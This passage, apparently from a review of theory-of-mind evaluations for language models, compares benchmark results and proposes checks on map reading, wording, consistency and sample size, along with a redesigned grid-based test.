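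If Alice expects Eve to find the code, she should choose other hints. The models that made this mistake seem to have treated their own knowledge as Eve's, and they did not use their predictions when choosing what to say. The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version, also called *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, compares these gaps to those of children under five. The comparison is loose because the children took simpler tests that didn't involve a strategic word game.

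### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the test-taker has to find out and how the other party behaves.

| Test | What the test-taker knows of the other mind | How the other party behaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP-ExploreToM | People believe what they see | Goes where it is sent | GPT-5 80%, people 55% |
| Graph teaching | The learner took the best route it knew | Follows the stated rule | Most LLMs close to ideal |
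| MindGames, revealed bot | Its knowledge and values | Follows a fixed rule | o3 65%, people 22% |
| MindGames, hidden bot | Nothing until it asks | Follows a fixed rule, never volunteers | o3 6%, people 29% |
| Decrypto, as Bob | Shared keywords and past hints | A person who chooses the hints freely | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17%, people 40% |

MindGames provides the best evidence that performance depends on what the test-taker has to find out, because its two bot conditions differ only in whether the bot's knowledge and values are hidden. Hiding them reduced o3's success rate from 65% to 6%.

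The learner's knowledge is also hidden in graph teaching, but the teacher already has all the evidence it can get. The prompt gives the route and the rule that connects it to what the learner knows, so the teacher has to infer that knowledge but never has to decide what to ask.

Even a fixed record of someone's behaviour can be hard to use when the rule is missing. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this with a game of hide-and-seek in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The seeker wins if the actions match, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs, many of which formed beliefs about the other player and updated them after every round, so the researchers knew exactly what those programs believed.

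GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, received records of past rounds. When it also knew the rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, it could usually calculate the opponent's next move almost perfectly. When it was given the opponent's current beliefs instead, it picked the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, compared with 67% without them. But when it had to work out the beliefs from the record alone, its estimates were less accurate than making the same guess every time. Asking it to state the opponent's beliefs before predicting the next move did not reliably improve its predictions. The samples were small, but GPT-5.4, which is about a year newer than o3, showed the same pattern as in MindGames.

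However, being told who knows what is not always enough. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a cook and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "Tuesday". If each knows the other's job, both should pick "galley". If only the cook knows the other's job, both should pick "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, the best choice is "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with either job.

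The instructions specify exactly what each player knows and what each knows about the other's knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, was right almost every time in the first two cases, but most of the other 13 models scored only 20% to 30% in the second. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared, as the models playing Alice had done in Decrypto. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, and the test included no OpenAI or Anthropic models.

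A plan's success depends on how well the planner predicts what the other party will do. In NCP-ExploreToM, Olivia leaves the break room when the test-taker sends her away and never comes back to check on the laptop. The learner in the teaching task always takes the best route it knows. A planner who knows how such partners behave can calculate the result of every action. Slater and colleagues accept that real people may refuse to cooperate or may follow instructions only loosely, which would make a plan's results less predictable.

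A partner who follows a fixed rule can be harder to persuade than a less predictable one. The bot in MindGames was predictable, yet it was the hardest target for o3 because only the right combination of facts would persuade it. Human targets were less predictable, but they could volunteer information and settle ties in the persuader's favour, so o3 could win without finding out much about them.

Differences between the models may also play a part. The published studies didn't test GPT-5 in MindGames or o3 on NCP-ExploreToM, and GPT-5 might have asked the bot better questions than o3 did. But these differences can't be the whole explanation, because o3's results changed so much with the condition, and GPT-4o, a weaker model from 2024, taught about as well as people did.

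*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent knew things the others didn't, such as which rooms it could enter, and could send only a limited number of messages. It had to work out what its partners needed to know, and the partners made their own decisions. On the harder half of the tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% of attempts, and none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts. When asked afterwards what its partners knew, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 44% of the time.

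The researchers had kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so their failures came mainly from the private information rather than from finding or moving objects. The scores are low partly by design, because the program that wrote the harder tasks used mostly examples that leading models, including GPT-5.4, had already failed. On the standard half, which relied on such examples slightly less, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18% of attempts.

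## Checking that a score reflects social reasoning

Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that fully informed agents could complete. An evaluator using the IR or IIP task needs similar checks, because a test-taker can fail by misreading the map or pass by following a shortcut, and the evaluator can't detect either from the score alone.

### Reading the map

To solve an IR problem, a test-taker has to know which trucks the actor could see at each point, and to solve an IIP problem, they have to know how far away both restaurants are at every step of four routes. Neither requires reasoning about minds, and small mistakes add up. Four routes of seven steps contain 28 steps, so a test-taker who reads each step correctly 99% of the time will misread at least one on about a quarter of the problems, however well they understand the observer.

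The evaluator can test map reading separately by asking which cells the actor can see from a given position and what the shortest route to each restaurant is. If a test-taker gets these questions wrong on the same maps where they fail the main task, the failure is poor evidence about their social reasoning. If they answer correctly but still choose a route that hides the goal, map reading is probably not the problem. The text version of the IR task already lists what the actor sees, so this check matters most for the IIP task and for versions that use pictures.

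Models have had trouble with grids. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on two sets of grid puzzles in which an agent collects energy or unlocks doors. The puzzles require no social reasoning, because nobody watches the agent. OpenAI's o3-mini did 116% better on the energy puzzles and 63% better on the door puzzles when it wrote a program to find the moves, and revised the program after seeing where it failed, than when it listed the moves itself. GPT-4o's programs used more energy than they collected, even after revision.

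A model's IIP score could depend on whether it is allowed to write and run code. To check this, evaluators could give every test-taker a small tool that returns the shortest distance between any two cells. Test-takers would still have to choose the signal themselves, so if scores rise a lot, difficulty reading the map was lowering them.

Newer models are much better at simple tasks, but they still make mistakes with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. A majority is unsurprising, since 58% of the questions included a picture, but extra reasoning also helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The researchers built the exam from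 questions that at least one model had failed, so it doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

An evaluator can check whether the format of a problem affects the score by giving the same problem in words, in coordinates and as an image. The actor, the observer and the right answer stay the same, so a large difference in scores between the three versions must come from the format.

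Varying the wording of each problem also helps. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model failed some school maths problems but solved 64% of them under at least one other wording. A model given enough wordings will sometimes succeed by luck, however, and it solved only 28% of them under most wordings. Its successes were also fragile, with 18% becoming failures under at least one other wording.

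To account for luck, Kelly and colleagues ask a model each question six times and calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. They then require the same consistency across four variants of each question. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%.

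A problem posed in words may still depend on physical knowledge. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman discuss an example in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Models that had passed the original version of the story still answered that Sam would believe the label. They may have reasoned wrongly about Sam's beliefs, or they may have failed to infer that Sam could see the popcorn through the bag. People also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a later study in which spelling out the physical implications removed many of the models' errors.

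The equivalent on a grid is to add a sentence such as "The wall hides truck Z from the actor". If the test-taker then corrects a wrong answer, it could reason about the actor's preferences but had not worked out what the actor saw. That may still count as a social failure, because knowing what someone else can see is arguably part of theory of mind. The evaluator should report the scores with and without the sentence.

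### Deciding whether the observer matters

Someone can read the map perfectly and still not realise that another person's beliefs matter. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether to think about someone else's mental states and how many layers deep to go, and then works out what those states are. They argue that tests of LLMs examine almost only the second step, because a question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" already specifies whose mental states to consider and at what depth.

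To support this, the researchers asked models how many layers each question in two false-belief benchmarks required. GPT-3.5 struggled, GPT-4o mini did well, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect but still got some of the belief questions wrong, so its mistakes on those benchmarks came mainly from the second step. Because the researchers asked about depth directly, the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would consider it unprompted. In MindGames, o1-preview's main weakness was in the first step, deciding to ask about the target's mind.

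The instructions for the IIP task also give away the first step by telling the test-taker to signal to an observer. A better set of problems would describe different situations and leave the test-taker to work out what the actor should do. For example, if the observer already knows which restaurant the actor prefers, the actor should take the shortest route. If the observer is on the phone and will look up only when the actor is halfway there, an early signal would be wasted. If the observer is a rival who wants the last table at X, the actor should hide its destination for as long as possible.

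A test-taker who makes the same early detour in all three has failed at the first step, while one who explains that the rival mustn't find out but then picks a route that reveals X has failed at the second.

An observer can also reason too much about other minds. Wagner and colleagues point out that deep reasoning takes effort, that cooperation often needs very little of it, and that someone who reasons too deeply about a cooperative partner may wrongly suspect harm. An IR problem could test for this by including an actor who steps around a puddle. An observer who interprets that step as a message has reasoned one level too deeply.

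### Predicting and inferring with the same model

Knowing how beliefs and desires lead to actions should help a test-taker both predict what someone will do and infer why they did it. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) used this idea to turn their fruit and film problems into a general proposal. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and look for three properties.

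The model should be *coherent*, meaning it should combine costs, beliefs and desires systematically. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the man's choice in all 243 versions of the fruit problem and compared its answers with several sets of rules, some of which ignored his beliefs, his desires or the distance. The rules that used all three matched GPT-4o's answers best. This was a fairly easy test, because the human-like answer was the nearby box 85% of the time.

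It should be *abstract*, meaning that it works the same way when the details change. In the film problem, the nearby box becomes a film starting in 5 minutes and the distant basket becomes a film starting in 90. Each fruit problem has an exact counterpart, so GPT-4o's answers to one should predict its answers to the other. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs, but only 0.48 for predicted actions and 0.18 for inferences about desires. Waiting 85 minutes may put a person off more than walking fifty steps, which could reasonably affect how confident the answers are, but it can hardly explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

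Finally, it should be *consistent*, meaning that its predictions and inferences agree. GPT-4o failed the strict version of this check, the comparison using Bayes' rule described earlier. Muchovej and colleagues reported a looser version in their earlier paper, in which they took the mental state GPT-4o had inferred and checked whether the model would predict the action it had just explained. It did so for 81% to 89% of the film problems.

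The expected score of close to 100% for a consistent system on the looser check is too high, because some of the problems have no good answer. For example, a man who thinks the box beside him holds both fruits has no reason to cross the room, whatever he likes, but the test includes cases where he does. Under the human-like rules, no desire explains the action in 5 of the 18 combinations of belief and action. An evaluator should leave these cases out. It would also help to give people the same questions, because their predictions and inferences may not agree perfectly either.

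The tests used only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they don't show whether current models have the same weakness. The method applies to any model that reports probabilities, and it would suit both grid tasks.

For the IR task, the evaluator could describe an actor who has seen four trucks and ask the test-taker what the actor would do next if it liked N best and Z second, then repeat the question for other orders. The evaluator can then apply Bayes' rule to these predictions to work out what the test-taker should conclude about the actor's preferences from its route. If the test-taker's actual conclusions are very different, they did not come from the same understanding of the actor as its predictions.

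For the IIP task, the test-taker could first play the observer, watching each of the four routes and saying how likely it is that the actor prefers X, and later play the actor on the same maps. If a model chooses Hybrid as the actor but recognised the goal sooner from Shortest as the observer, it probably didn't choose Hybrid by imagining what an observer would think. It may have learned only that detours score well.

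### Does it matter how the answer comes about?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of the disagreement about LLMs and theory of mind comes from people using the term in two ways. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Positive results mostly support the first claim, and many of the negative ones, such as failures on slightly altered stories, are evidence against the second, so both sets of results can be right.

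They would rather test the computation. They compare a model to a calculator that stores multiplication problems in a table and adds the correct answer whenever someone catches a mistake. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. Something similar could happen if a company trains its model on every published failure, a practice they call "training away". They recommend testing open models, because a company can't quietly change a copy that researchers already have.

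Training can also raise a model's benchmark score without teaching it to spell out what anyone believes. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) reached high accuracy while their written reasoning became short and lost much of its meaning. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to track beliefs in a way readers could follow. The smaller models' short reasoning is weak evidence about what they compute internally.

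Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also call most theory of mind benchmarks "broken", but for nearly the opposite reason. They think test designers pay too little attention to what a model does. A person who can predict someone's behaviour normally uses the prediction, and test designers have assumed the same of LLMs.

The researchers checked this with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A player gained a point for a win and lost a point for a loss. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, yet it scored 0.97 points per round less than a perfect player, about the same as choosing at random. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have scored only 0.05 points per round less than a perfect player. Even when the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B,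 the opponent's next move, it did worse than a simple learning program that wasn't told.

A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, had the reverse problem. It played almost perfectly against the same kind of opponent but predicted the opponent's moves correctly only 64% of the time. The model played almost as badly as Llama 2 when the opponent's moves depended on what the model had just done.

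*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes a gap between what models predict about others and what the models themselves do. The gap isn't universal, since GPT-5 was about as good at changing characters' beliefs as at answering questions about those beliefs.

Riemer and colleagues argue that a model that adapts well to its partners doesn't need an explicit representation of their minds. This is a strong argument for someone who only wants to know how a model will affect people, because the effect is the same whether or not the model used a theory of mind to produce it. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, o3 showed no sign of planning around its target's hidden mental states when the target was a bot, yet it was at least as persuasive as people when the targets were human.

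How a model computes its answers matters when someone wants to predict what it will do in untested situations. The calculator with the table can solve the problems it has stored but no others. An evaluator can't inspect every computation, but can use problems where known shortcuts fail. Riemer and colleagues should also welcome such problems, because they want to measure how well a model adapts to an unfamiliar partner. By their standard, the IIP task is incomplete, because the observer never responds and the test-taker has nothing to adapt to.

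### How many answers are enough?

All of these checks compare scores, and small samples can make a comparison meaningless. In the 2024 experiment, people in the text group got 48% of IR answers right under the Strict rule before the solved example and 64% after it. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of that size between two separate groups. The number of answers needed from each group is approximately

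n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With 0.48 and 0.64, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0256 = 147, so each group should provide about 150 answers. With 20 answers per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 18%. Smaller differences need far more data, with about 385 answers per group to tell 50% from 60% and almost 1,500 to tell 60% from 65%.

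The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but one person's six answers usually aren't, since someone who misunderstands the first problem will probably misunderstand the others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the total has to be divided by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 to get the equivalent number of independent answers. The text group's 264 answers before the example would then count as 132, and the 88 answers after it, two per person, would count as about 73. Since the same people answered both times, comparing each person's answers before and after the example would recover some of the lost precision.

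Running a model ten times on one map doesn't produce ten independent answers, and a map and its mirror image are nearly the same problem. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by treating each group of four related questions as a unit when they calculate a score's uncertainty. An evaluator could do the same with maps that share a layout.

### An improved test

An improved version of the benchmark could keep the trucks, restaurants and grids but change what test-takers know and how they answer.

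| | Inverse reasoning | Inverse inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated walking cost | What each truck is worth to an actor, from first choice to last, and the cost of a step | Points lost for each step |
| Answer | The probability that each truck is the favourite | A route of the test-taker's own |
| Standard | An exact calculation | The conclusions of people who watch the route |
| Map question | Which trucks can the actor see from here? | How far is each restaurant from here? |
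| Comparison | The same route when walking is free | The same map with nobody watching |
| Held-out type | Two trucks are absent | The observer can see only half the map |

Asking for probabilities solves the problem of the actor who takes the last truck, Y. When walking takes no effort, the observer should be 80% sure that Y is the favourite. The evaluator can penalise the answer by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if Y is the favourite and 0 if it isn't. Over many such problems, the average penalty is 0.16 for answering 80%, 0.20 for answering 100% and 0.25 for answering 50%. The observer therefore does best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports.

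In the IIP task, the test-taker could start with 30 points, lose one for every step until the observers are at least 80% sure of the goal, and also lose a stated amount for every step of the whole route. On the earlier map with walls in the middle, the short route to X takes seven steps and reveals the goal only at the end, while the long route takes nine steps and reveals it after two. If the stated amount is 1 point, the long route scores 19 and the short route 16. If it is 3 points, the short route scores 2 and the long route 1. A test-taker who always signals, or never does, will choose the lower-scoring route in one of the two versions.

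If test-takers draw their own routes, a model may try to move through a wall, which is the problem that led Wang and colleagues to use multiple choice. A program could reject the illegal move, prompt the model for another and count the rejections separately.

The observers should rate the route after each step without knowing whether a person or a model drew it, and nobody should see the same map twice. Collecting these ratings is the expensive part of the test. If a test-taker draws 150 routes and ten people watch each one, the test needs 1,500 viewings, and the next test-taker's routes will need new ones. Researchers could save money by reusing the ratings whenever two test-takers draw the same route.

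People and models should get the same instructions, practice problems and feedback, all in one session or conversation. If models can run code, people should at least have the distance tool. The practice problems should use several layouts. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) reports that models often mixed details of a solved example into the new problem, especially when the task involved a spatial layout. If a model's answer mentions a truck that was only in the practice problem, the evaluator will know that the model made this mistake.

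No test-taker should practise on the held-out types, and the researchers should keep them private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest back. A company still receives private questions when an evaluator tests a model on the company's servers, so generating new maps for every test would be safer. The evaluator can then compare how much people's and models' scores drop from the practised types to the held-out ones. A test-taker that has learned only patterns should do much worse on the held-out types, as T5 did.
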